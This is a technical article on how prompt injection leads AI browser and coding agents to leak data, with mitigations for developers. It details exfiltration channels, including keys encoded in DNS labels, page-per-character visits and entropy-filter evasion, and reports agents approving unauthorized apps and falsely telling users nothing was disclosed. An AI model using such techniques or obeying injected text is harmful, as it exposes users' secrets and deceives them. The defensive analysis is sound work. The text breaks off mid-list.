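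There is a reasonable case for a warning, since no developer of AI models has found a way to make a model reliably ignore hostile instructions. But Google could address the other failures in this attack without first solving prompt injection, for example by removing Webhook.site from a list or requiring approval before a tool fetched an outside address. Rehberger called the problems he found "relatively simple bug fixes". He had reported several of them in May 2025 to Windsurf, whose code Google licensed for Antigravity.

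### What Google has changed since

Google has since added stricter modes, more detailed permissions and a sandbox for terminal commands. The sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a program can reach. DeepakNess reported in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* that the sandbox was available first on macOS and was off by default when Google introduced it.

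The recommended setup also changed. *Google Antigravity*, an independent installation guide that reproduces the choices from a later version of Google's tutorial, marks "Review-driven development" as recommended. Under this policy, the agent asks for review before running terminal commands. The guide also lists a new "Secure mode" that restricts external access.

By October 2026, the application had four permission presets, according to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, which summarizes Google's documentation. The Default preset runs terminal commands in the sandbox without asking, but asks before running them outside it or using the web. The Turbo preset turns the sandbox off and allows commands and web access without approval. Google's business edition has separate defaults, listed in Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*.

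| Control | Recommended settings, November 2025 | Default preset, October 2026 | Business edition, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands | Agent decides when to ask | Run freely in a sandbox; ask outside it | Run without asking, with the sandbox off |
| Browser and web access | Browser opens allowlisted sites, including Webhook.site | Ask | Browser off; if turned on, no addresses blocked until an administrator sets a list |

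PromptArmor's attack would be harder to carry out under the Default preset. The sandbox gives terminal commands no network access unless the user grants it, so curl can't reach an address the user hasn't approved. This corrects the main weakness of the old allowlist, which applied only to the browser. However, when a user gives permission to read a site, terminal commands can contact it too.

The sandbox may not keep the agent away from the keys, because commands inside it can use the project's folder, where the `.env` file was in the demonstration. Google has added a separate rule for such files. In *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum about the command-line version, xfox reported that reading `.env` was set to require approval but Gemini read it anyway. According to the reply, testing did not reproduce the problem, and the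 agent asked every time. The thread does not establish that the rule fails, but Agentpedia advises users who want firm protection to add an explicit rule that denies access to the file.

By default, an agent in the business edition cannot use the browser until an administrator allows it, so the last step of PromptArmor's attack would fail. But the defaults also let terminal commands run without approval or a sandbox, and Google Cloud notes that the list of allowed addresses applies only to the browser agent. Even without the browser, a misled agent could still try to send data from the terminal unless the company restricts its network in some other way. Google Cloud acknowledges the risk of prompt injection. It recommends that administrators require review of terminal commands or confine them to the sandbox, and that they limit the browser to named addresses.

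The status of Webhook.site is less clear. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Security Guide*, updated in March 2026, reported that the site was still on the default allowlist and that Google had classified a similar leak through it as intended behaviour. That account of Google's position is second-hand, and the permissions have changed considerably since then. According to Google's current tutorial, users can set allowed and blocked addresses for each project, and the browser subagent asks for permission before it connects to Chrome. Since version 2.31.0, released on 9 November 2026, the browser agent also asks for approval before it downloads a file, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes*. This protects more against unwanted files than against data theft.

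Users who want tighter control can turn on Strict mode. In the editor, it requires review before terminal commands and browser scripts run, even for commands the user has put on the allowlist. The command-line version has a similar setting. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* (2026) says that this setting lets the agent use reading tools freely but requires it to ask before doing anything else. Free use of reading tools still calls for caution, because Rehberger's page-fetching leak sent the data out through one.

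Even the strictest settings work only if they cover every tool. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) reported that researchers bypassed Secure mode through a file-search tool that ran before the mode's checks. Google patched the flaw on 28 February 2026.

Some users have wanted fewer checks. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken* (x43), a user complained that the agent still asked for permission every few seconds, even with the most permissive settings. Someone replied that the browser had a separate allowlist and suggested adding an asterisk, which permits every address.

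## The ways data can leave, and what network limits stop

An attacker can receive stolen data even if the agent never opens a page on the attacker's site. A channel is any route by which data can leave, including routes that nobody designed to carry messages. A browser provides several channels, and a network limit may close some of them and leave others open.

### Channels from an agent's browser

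| Channel | What the recipient sees | A control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Page address | The full address, including any text added to it | A list of permitted sites, or a check on the exact address |
| Image that loads automatically | The image's full address, without a click | Blocking images from outside sites |
| Form | The contents of every field | A list that excludes sites where strangers can create forms |
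| File upload | The whole file, usually with its name | A limit on the files the browser can read |
| Domain-name lookup | The name, visible to whoever runs the domain's name server or watches unencrypted traffic | Refusing to look up names that are not on an exact list |
| Search query | The query, visible to the search company and sometimes to site owners | Turning off live search once the agent has read private data |
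| Public post on a permitted site | The post, which anyone can read | Read-only access to the site |
| Redirect | The address to which a permitted site forwards the browser | Checking every address in the chain |

When a browser requests a web address, the site's owner receives any text in that address, even if the page does not exist. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it hides the address from everyone except the site that receives it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an agent can also make such a request in the background, when it loads an embedded image or previews a link.

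In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) demonstrated the image channel in Google Antigravity, seven months after PromptArmor's attack. Their web page looked empty, but its title contained a fake log of a failed software build and instructions for repairing it. The user told Antigravity to do what the page said. The agent printed the computer's environment variables, settings in which developers often keep keys, and found an API key the researchers had planted. It then added to the chat an image whose address contained the key. When the chat window requested the image, the key appeared in the attacker's log.

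The agent read the key with a terminal command but didn't use one to send it, so a monitor that checked only for network commands would have missed the theft. Antigravity's approval prompt described the action as generating a "visual debug token" and showed neither the command nor the destination. The test favoured the attacker, since the user had told the agent to follow the page's instructions, but it still shows that in June 2026 an attacker could send data out through Antigravity's image display.

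Developers can close this channel by refusing to load outside images. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that Microsoft did this in Bing Chat in May 2023, using a header that tells the browser which sites a page may load content from. Agents that reply through Slack or Telegram need a similar limit on link previews. PromptArmor points out that these applications request a linked page to build the preview, so data in the link can leave before the user clicks anything.

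Forms and uploads can carry far more text than a web address. Browsers usually send them with POST, the web's standard method for submitting data, and use GET to fetch pages. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting in the cloud version of Codex that blocks POST and other methods for changing data. The setting stops ordinary uploads, but not text in an address or forms submitted with GET. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) describes how an attacker can collect answers through Google Forms with a GET request to `docs.google.com`, a domain that many companies permit.

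Public posts are harder to block by address, because the agent may need the same site for its work. A coding agent downloads packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, but anyone with a free account can also publish a package there. The same problem arises with GitHub's public repositories and gists, which are short shared files. The agent doesn't need an account, because the attacker's instructions can include a key for the attacker's account. In an attack on Instagram, Trail of Bits sent a direct message that led the agent to collect contact names or parts of other messages. An agent with a tool for using the page could send them back through Instagram's own chat.

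Redirects can get around any control that checks only the first address. Many legitimate sites have links that forward visitors to other sites, for example to count clicks. If the browser follows such a link without checking the new address, it can send data to a site that the control would have blocked.

### Lookups and searches

Trail of Bits also found two ways to send data out using permitted sites without posting anything on them. Before a browser can contact a site, it sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that finds the matching network address. Trail of Bits had the agent open an address containing the stolen text, such as `leaked-data.wikipedia.org`. The page could not load because no such site exists, but the lookup had already sent the text out of the computer.

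The attacker doesn't run Wikipedia's name servers, so this version works only if the lookup is unencrypted and the attacker can watch it in transit, perhaps from the same public Wi-Fi network. An attacker who owns a domain has an easier method, because the resolver sends lookups for names in that domain to the attacker's own name server. Encrypting the connection between the computer and the resolver does not prevent this.

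An exact list of allowed names would block both versions if the check comes before the lookup. Many lists are looser. For example, an entry for a domain in GitHub's firewall for its coding agent also permits all its subdomains. This is convenient for a company with many servers, but it would also allow invented names under that domain.

To send data out through a search, Trail of Bits combined the stolen text with rare search terms. Google Search Console gives site owners information about the searches in which their pages appear, so an attacker with a page that matches the rare terms can watch for the query. The agent contacts only Google, so a list of permitted sites that includes Google cannot stop this. Blocking Google would also prevent ordinary research.

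By default, the local version of Codex takes search results from an index that OpenAI maintains, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI says it does this to reduce exposure to malicious live pages. Using the index should also make the Search Console method harder, because the agent's query does not trigger a live Google search.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied leaks of this kind long before the web existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a fault that produces wrong results, usually leaves no evidence.

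Agents can leak data just as quietly. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 attacks on an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. In 423 of them, the agent sent a request to the attacker's server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless.

Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a file.
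- Legitimate channels carry information that the owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example was the bill for using the program, which could encode some of the customer's data in the amount.
- Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". A program could alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, and another program could read the pattern from changes in the computer's speed.

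A browser agent has versions of all three kinds of channel. A public post works like the file. A search query works like the bill, because it has a proper recipient but can contain extra information. A lookup for a site that does not exist is closer to a covert channel, because the lookup system is meant to find addresses, not deliver messages.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the program calls no other program. He described this rule as "quite impractical", since even an innocent request to the operating system could leak data. A less severe rule lets the program call others as long as each one is either trustworthy or confined too. The designers of the trusted programs must then find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a moderately complex system, and a browser is far more complex than the systems he had in mind.

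He also proposed masking, which means letting the customer decide everything that enters a channel. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from published prices, so the program could not hide a message in it. The equivalent for a browser agent would be a fixed list of complete addresses, chosen before the agent reads any private data. This could work for a test of five known pages, but not for open-ended research.

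Closing covert channels can also slow a system down. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little effect on efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson had suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage: limiting how much data a covert channel could carry.

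### Why limits on volume do not protect keys

A limit on data volume can protect a large database, but a key is short enough to fit in a single lookup. If each character is one of 64 possible symbols, it holds 6 bits, so a 40-character key holds 240 bits.

Domain names do not distinguish capital letters from small ones, so an attacker can't reliably put such a key in a name unchanged. Hexadecimal notation avoids this problem because it uses only 16 symbols, the digits and the letters a to f. Each symbol holds 4 bits, so the key takes 240 ÷ 4 = 60 characters. A label, the part of a domain name between two dots, can have up to 63 characters, so the key fits in one label and one lookup can carry it.

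At the same 240 bits per lookup, a 10-megabyte customer file would need more than 330,000 lookups. A monitor could easily detect that many, but one more lookup among the hundreds in an ordinary browsing session would not stand out.

Filters that search requests for secrets have a related weakness. Lan and colleagues included one that blocks values with an entropy above 4.0 bits per character. Entropy measures how unpredictable a text's characters are, and random keys score high. But hexadecimal text has only 16 symbols, so it can't score above 4.0, and this filter would let the encoded key pass. The experiment didn't test that case. With the filter on, the agent never tried to send data in the 30 runs, so the filter's own effect is unknown.

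An attacker can also split a secret into fragments that could each look like routine usage data. In half of their attacks, Lan and colleagues told the agent to send the secret in four fragments. The small model was worse at this. Depending on where the instructions were on the page, it contacted the attacker's server in 60% to 90% of these runs, compared with 97% to 100% when told to send the secret whole. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes with the fragments, if it followed the instructions at all.

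### Where each control acts

Controls differ in what they cover. A list inside the browser tool covers only that tool, a check on generated addresses covers the requests that pass through it, and a proxy covers the programs that send their traffic to it. A sandbox can cover everything running inside it if it has egress control, which means the network or operating system limits where a program can send data.

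Playwright's MCP server has the first kind of control. A developer can list the origins that the browser may request and those it must not. Playwright states that these lists are "not a security boundary" and that "they do not affect redirects and can be worked around deliberately". It recommends relying on permissions in the client, the program that runs the agent. The lists can still prevent accidents, such as an agent following a link from the test site to the live shop and placing a real order.

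OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. It maintains an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can automatically fetch any address in the index. If an address is not there, the system either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. A new address containing a stolen key would not be in the index, even if it belonged to a well-known site.

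This check blocks the simple attack, but the agent can still reveal information through which public pages it visits. Embrace The Red describes how an attacker could publish one page for each letter and digit, wait for the crawler to index them, and have the agent visit the pages that spell out a secret. With 64 pages, each visit conveys 6 bits, so the 40-character key would take 40 visits. Using 4,096 pages would raise that to 12 bits per visit and cut the number of visits to 20.

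Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would interfere with sending repeated characters. An attacker could get around this by creating a separate set of 64 pages for each position in the key, or 2,560 pages in all. That takes much more preparation than logging one request, and the agent would have to follow a long and strange list of instructions without making a mistake. The check therefore makes theft considerably harder, but not impossible.

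The mechanism also has to be in place wherever the product loads an address. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, but Embrace The Red found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the current mechanism also covers page visits in the Atlas browser and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent.

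A proxy is a program that receives web requests and forwards or blocks them. It handles redirects better than a list checked only against the first address, because the browser sends a separate request for each step. It also covers images and scripts, not just the pages the agent deliberately opens. But unless it decrypts the traffic, a proxy on an encrypted connection can normally read the site's name but not the rest of the address, so it can't distinguish a company's own GitHub repository from a stranger's.

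Playwright can send the browser's traffic through a proxy. Codex has an optional proxy for terminal commands and the programs they start. Once a developer turns it on, it blocks every outside site the developer hasn't allowed. It also checks whether an allowed domain name leads to a private network address, which OpenAI says reduces the risk from DNS rebinding but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI advises developers who expect attacks through DNS to "enforce egress controls at a lower layer too".

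Limits on outbound traffic at that lower layer apply whether or not a program uses a proxy. On a developer's own computer, Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access by default. In the cloud version, scripts that install software run first with full internet access, then the agent starts without it. OpenAI also removes the secrets configured for the cloud environment before the agent starts, so a misled agent can't read them there.

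Lan and colleagues compared a network limit with written warnings to the model. With no defence, the agent leaked data in all 30 runs. A system prompt telling it never to follow instructions from web content reduced this to 20 runs, and adding markers around the untrusted text reduced it to 17. With a list of permitted domains, the agent attempted the leak in every run, but the list blocked every attempt without any help from the model. The model was small and the attacker's domain was clearly outside the list, so the experiment provides little evidence about newer models or about theft through permitted sites.

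Sandboxes can have gaps, and domain-name lookups have been a recurring one. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a route to the public internet from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the route used these lookups, that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February, and that there was no evidence of malicious use. BeyondTrust (2026) found a similar gap in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, whose Sandbox mode allowed lookups even though Amazon had advertised it as providing "complete isolation". Amazon closed the route after BeyondTrust published the finding.

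Permitted sites are a more lasting weakness. The list of common development sites that Codex's cloud version offers includes `github.com`, `npmjs.org` and `google.com`, and GitHub's recommended list for its coding agent also includes the main package registries. Developers need these sites to install software, but an attacker can publish on several of them, just as PromptArmor's attacker could read a log at Webhook.site. Codex's restriction to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests helps because publishing a package requires a method that the restriction blocks.

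PromptArmor advises developers to permit the narrowest possible address. A developer who needs one storage folder on Amazon's cloud might permit every name ending in `amazonaws.com`, but any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can create a folder with such a name. GitHub's firewall accepts rules for a particular path on a site, which can limit an agent to one project on a shared server.

### When the tested application sends the data

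A browser that can open only the local application may still leak data through that application. Web applications usually have a part that runs in the browser and a server that runs as a separate program. When an agent submits text through a form, the browser sends it to the server at a local address, which is on the browser's list of allowed addresses. That list does not restrict the server's own requests, so the server can then forward the text to any outside site that its network access allows.

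Some applications forward data by design. A support form may email its contents, and a shop may report errors to an outside monitoring company. A misled agent could also create a leak by adding an outside address to the form's server code and then testing the form with stolen text. The browser log would show only a visit to localhost and a successful submission.

Under Lampson's rule about calling other programs, the application must be either trustworthy or also confined, because the agent's browser calls it. An application whose code the agent has just changed should not count as trustworthy.

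Network limits may not cover every part of an agent's system. GitHub, for example, restricts its coding agent's internet access with a firewall, but the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its terminal tool. It does not cover programs that start during the configured setup steps, or MCP servers, including the one that controls the test browser. GitHub separately restricts that browser to local pages by default.

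The firewall therefore limits the application's outside connections if the agent starts the application from the terminal, but not if a developer has the setup steps start it. In the second case, the browser would still open only local pages, but the application behind them could contact any site. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that developers should not treat it as a complete security solution.

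When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This helps developers notice an attack or a missing entry in the allowlist. But in a public repository, the warning could itself leak stolen text if the command contains it and GitHub does not remove it.

Codex users can create a similar gap on their own computers. The sandbox's network rules cover the commands Codex runs and any programs those commands start. But a server the developer started in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox, has the developer's normal network access. The built-in browser needs to reach that server for the test, and the browser's separate list of permitted websites does not control what the server does next. Developers can avoid this by running the application inside the same sandbox as the agent.

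OpenAI takes that approach with small applications that ChatGPT builds in its Canvas feature. They run in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communications and ask the user for consent. For larger applications, developers can block outside access for the browser, terminal and application together, as Yao and colleagues did.

The network block applies only during the test, but the code an agent writes stays in the application afterward. An agent could add a request to an outside address that fails in the sandbox but works after the company releases the application, when the server handles real customers' data. Lampson's list of leaks included a program that stores data and passes it on later. Developers therefore need to check an agent's changes for new outside addresses before release, even if no data left during the test.

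## Logged-in accounts and the separation between websites

The accounts logged in on an agent's browser largely determine what data it can access and send, even when a network limit controls where the data can go. An agent working in a user's session doesn't need the password, because the sites treat its requests as the user's own.

### Acting without the password

An agent logged in to an account can also give an outsider lasting access to it. Many services let users connect other companies' applications, such as a calendar tool that reads email. The service shows a consent screen that names the application, and the user clicks a button to approve it. In consent phishing, attackers register their own application and trick a signed-in person into clicking that button. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether text on a web page could get an agent to click the button.

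In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page said that someone had to clear an access review before the export could proceed, and it linked to a consent screen. The agent followed the link, approved an application the user had never mentioned, and reported that it had removed the obstacle. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks. A note led it to register a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends notices of account events. The service would have sent the account's billing events to an outside server.

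The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Without a defence, they completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attacks. In 92 runs with a harmless note in the same place, they never attempted it. Some real services require users to enter their password again before granting access. The test server did not, so the result applies to services without that step.

In both attacks, the outsider collects the private data later from the service, so the data doesn't have to leave the agent's browser. Limiting the agent's network access does not affect that collection.

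### How an agent carries data between sites

The same-origin policy stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data. The browser labels each page's scripts with the page's origin, and it labels each site's cookies, stored data and page contents in the same way. The browser blocks a script from reading any data whose label differs from the script's own.

The policy also covers frames, which display one page inside another. A malicious site might be able to show the user's bank in a frame, but its scripts could not read the frame's contents.

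An agent can move data between sites without a script. For example, it might read a delivery address in the user's webmail and later type that address into a comment on a public forum. No forum script requests data from the webmail site, so the browser has no labels to compare.

A person who copies the address by hand has decided to share it. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore treat manual copying as authorised, but consider that an agent violates the policy if it moves data between origins without the user's approval.

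### What seven browsers allowed

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how seven agentic browsers handle this separation (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built simple pages on two domains and put different facts about an invented person called Alice on each. For example, they wrote that Alice liked cats on an outer page and that she liked horses in a frame from the other domain. If the agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the frame.

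They also asked each agent to type text into a page, first with instructions from the user and then with instructions from the page. In the second case, the user told the agent to take any actions the page specified.

| Browser | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed at the user's request | Typed at the page's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
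| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

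A "no" means the agent did not do it in at least four attempts, which could be because of a technical limit or because the model refused. Firefox's limit was clearly technical, because its agent received only the text of the outer page. All seven browsers gave their agents the page as the signed-in user saw it, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only in its logged-in setting. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

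The researchers used Atlas's Agent Mode to steal data from another site. Their malicious page contained a frame from that site, a form, and instructions to include the frame's contents in any summary and enter the summary in the form. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed the instructions, and the form automatically sent the summary to the attacker's server.

This version works against a real account only under two further conditions. The private site must let other sites display it in a frame, and its cookie settings must let the browser send the user's login cookies from inside that frame. Otherwise the frame stays empty or shows a login page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that restrictions on framing and cookies generally keep secrets out of such frames on the modern web.

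The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame stealing text from the page around it. A malicious advertisement could do this on a page where the user has signed in. Neither condition applies in this case because the private page is the outer one, but the attack requires the site to carry content from outsiders.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the technical preconditions for the attack, since their agents could read frames from other sites and type into pages. The researchers found no working prompt injection for these three, but they had not tried to develop sophisticated ones. In all three, the separation between sites depended on whether the model resisted malicious text.

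Claude for Chrome matters most to software testers because Claude Code can use the same extension. It was the only agent tested that could run its own scripts in a page, including inside frames from other sites. In a demonstration, instructions in a frame led Claude to alter the surrounding page, which belonged to a different site. Claude asked the user for confirmation first, even though the researchers had set it to act without asking.

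Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The objection has some merit, since the researchers used a simplified injection on test pages and did not measure how often Atlas would follow a malicious page's instructions in normal use. But they did show that nothing in the browser stopped the transfer once the model followed the instructions. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. According to the paper, Perplexity did not reply either, but a University of Washington article says that the company declined the report.

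Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work. Edge was among the more restrictive browsers in the study, but only its agent freely read tabs from other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be cautious with agentic browsers in general and with Claude for Chrome in particular.

### When the agent opens the private page itself

An attacker does not need a frame if the agent can open the private page directly. Trail of Bits demonstrated this by putting instructions in a GitHub gist. When the user asked the agent to summarize the gist, it opened another site where the user was logged in and found the user's name there. It then opened an address containing the name. The attack worked because the browser automatically attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests.

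Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. The browser attaches that site's cookies, so the site may carry out the request. The same-origin policy normally stops the malicious page from reading the reply, but an agent can read it and pass it on.

Websites defend against forged requests by checking that each one comes from their own form, often with a secret value that other sites can't read. Hossen points out that this check doesn't help against a misled agent, because the agent loads the real form and submits it as the user would.

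Cookies can also keep a user signed in to an attacker's account. Trail of Bits built a page with a hidden instruction to open a login link for such an account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the browser in. A user who did not notice might then enter private information that the attacker could read.

Trail of Bits did not name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure, and it gave no success rates.

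### How often agents leak between sites

Wang and colleagues measured the problem with a benchmark, SOPBench. It has ten categories of source page, including banking, email and pharmacy accounts, and five destinations: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic, and the people on them are invented. In a typical run, the user asks the agent to do something with private information on a source page, then sends the agent to a destination to write a comment or fill in a form. The destination contains a malicious instruction to include the private information. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

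The researchers tested five browsers, using six models in total. They ran the commercial browsers by hand, three times for each of the 50 pairings of source and destination. The table shows the number of violations in 30 runs per destination for three of the commercial browser and model combinations.

| Destination | Atlas with GPT-5.5 | Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
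| X | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| Discord | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| GitHub | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| Reddit | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Google Forms | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| All (of 150) | 99 | 92 | 100 |

Comet with GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Three runs are too few to compare individual pairings, but every combination had a high total, and Google Forms was the worst destination in each. This is perhaps because the attacker controls the whole form and the agent's task is to fill it in. A request for a customer's address also looks more natural in a form than in a comment thread.

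The researchers could automate tests of the open-source browsers, and they ran each pairing 100 times. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in an average of 20% of runs on Reddit and 98% on Google Forms. The Reddit average rose to 54% when the researchers had GPT-5.4 refine the malicious text over repeated attempts. A low rate against handwritten attacks is therefore weak evidence that a browser is safe from a persistent attacker.

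The researchers also tested BrowserOS without an attacker. The user asked the agent to summarize a whole page, which included a frame from a private account, and to write the summary in a text box on that page. The agent copied private data into the box in every run. This result is weak evidence about ordinary browsing, since a summary of the whole page could reasonably include the frame. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no malicious text, the researchers saw no violations.

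That result covers only text the agent writes. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can also reveal a private fact through their choice of link. In one task, the agent looked up the user's role in a trade union, then registered the user for an event on another website. The event site offered registration through several organisations, including the union, or without any organisation. Clicking the union's link revealed the user's membership to the event site.

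The user had told the agent not to share personal details with any website, and the neutral option always worked. Even so, agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They rarely revealed where the user banked or received health care, but very often revealed an occupation or subscription level. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user it had disclosed nothing.

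Every session began with a fresh browser profile, so the fact passed from one site to the other in the agent's context. Clearing cookies between sites does not clear that context. To keep two sites separate, a developer needs to start a new agent session as well as a new browser session.

### Choosing a browser profile

Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's tools in a separate browser that cannot use the user's cookies, history or stored data. This would have stopped the cookie attack, because the agent would have seen only the public version of the site. But it prevents the agent from using any service that needs the user's login. Users can sign in through the separate browser when a task requires it, but this takes time and gives the agent access to that account again.

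Playwright's MCP server offers three arrangements, described in Playwright's *Profile & State* and Playwright's *Connecting to Browsers*.

| Arrangement | Logins the agent can use | Cost to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent profile (default) | Any left from earlier sessions on the same project | Little effort, but old logins accumulate and can affect test results |
| Isolated mode | None, unless the developer loads a saved login | Signing in again, or maintaining a file of saved logins |
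| Existing tabs, through an extension | Those in the developer's own browser | Almost no setup, but real accounts are exposed |

The persistent default separates projects but not the tasks within a project. If a developer signs in to a payment dashboard on Monday, the agent may still be logged in on Thursday when it reads an unfamiliar documentation page. Isolated mode prevents this by writing nothing to disk.

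A developer can load a saved login into isolated mode to avoid signing in every time. Playwright recommends storing the login file in a folder that Git ignores. This keeps the file out of the shared code, but a coding agent may still be able to open it from the terminal, as Gemini did with the `.env` file in the Antigravity demonstration.

Playwright suggests connecting to existing tabs when a login involves several steps or a page depends on an installed browser extension. In a tutorial on debbie.codes, Copilot changed the pronouns on a real GitHub profile this way without having to log in. The tutorial recommends the method for testing real sessions "without worry". The agent needed only one profile page, but it could also have opened the account's private repositories through the same session. Chrome's own live-session connection offers the same convenience and carries the same risk of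 giving an agent more access than it needs.

A browser profile created only for the agent is a reasonable compromise. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends one that contains only the accounts the task requires, with no unlocked password manager and no unrelated tabs. It warns that an incognito window does not isolate accounts if the extension and the login are still available in it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), which covers a general-purpose agent, adds that people who share an agent should not share its browser profile, because one person's session can expose data to another.

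### Test accounts and invented data

A clean profile limits which accounts an agent can use, and if those are test accounts, the agent does less damage by misusing one. Stolen data about an invented customer has no value, and the developer can delete the whole account after the test, which would also remove any application the agent had wrongly approved.

Test accounts can reproduce even some faults that appear only with two users, such as the missing sidebar entry in Focalboard described earlier, because both users can be fictitious. The data in these accounts is also easy to invent. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 generate the bank statements, prescriptions and travel bookings for SOPBench, and a developer could fill a test account in the same way.

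The test account has to be separate from real ones. A test user in a company's actual workspace may be able to read colleagues' documents, so the developer needs a separate workspace too. Someone also has to keep the account up to date, because one with last year's permissions may not reproduce a fault that current customers see.

Short-lived credentials are useful when a test needs a real service. If a login expires after an hour, a thief who copies its cookie has at most an hour to use it. But an agent can read an inbox in seconds, and a webhook or an approved application can keep working after the login expires. Developers therefore need to check the account for webhooks and connected applications after the test and remove any they did not intend to add.

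### A fault in one customer's account

The hardest case is a fault that appears only in a real customer's account. Suppose an accounting application shows one customer a blank invoice page because an old invoice contains a currency code that the current software does not recognise. Every test account works, because the developer created them all after the format changed. Nobody yet knows that the currency code is the cause, so the developer does not know to add it to the test data.

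The developer can first open the account without the agent and check the browser's console and network log, which may show which request failed. The developer then removes the private values and gives the agent the error message and the structure of the response. The agent uses these to try to build an invented invoice that fails in the same way. This keeps the customer's data away from the agent, but the developer has to do much of the investigation.

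If that fails, the developer can make a masked copy of the account, replacing names and amounts while keeping dates, text lengths and unusual characters. Masking can accidentally remove the fault, for example if the masking program rewrites every currency code in the current format. It can also leave enough detail to identify the customer.

The last option is to let the agent into the real account under tight restrictions. The developer gives it a new context and an empty profile, signs in with a short-lived, read-only login, and blocks every site except the application. Read-only access matters because text that outsiders have put in the account, such as a note on an invoice, could otherwise mislead the agent into sending data through the application's own messages. If the fault appears only when someone saves a change, the developer has to do that step by hand.

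Even then, the agent normally sends what it reads from the page to the servers of the company that runs the model. Trail of Bits treats those servers as a separate trust zone because the user can't control the data there. If the customer's contract forbids sharing the data with that company, the developer has to investigate without the agent or run a model on their own machines.

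## Rules enforced outside the model

Some tests need both an outside page and an application or account that holds a secret, so a developer can't remove either one. Code in the browser or the harness can still check each action the agent proposes against rules that a misled model cannot change, and then allow the action, block it or ask the user.

An allowlist of sites is also enforced outside the model, but it applies the same limits regardless of what the agent has read. In several newer designs, the limits also depend on which pages the agent has read, who wrote each part of a page, or who may receive it.

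An example shows how these designs differ. A developer asks an agent to read an online guide to a payment library and then test a checkout page at `http://localhost:3000`. The application's settings page displays a working key for the payment service. The guide contains a hidden instruction to send that key to an attacker.

### Limits by origin

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The harness would keep a list of every origin the agent has read from during a chat session, and the length of the list would determine which requests the agent can make:

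- With no origins on the list, the agent can make any request.
- With one origin, it can make requests only to that origin.
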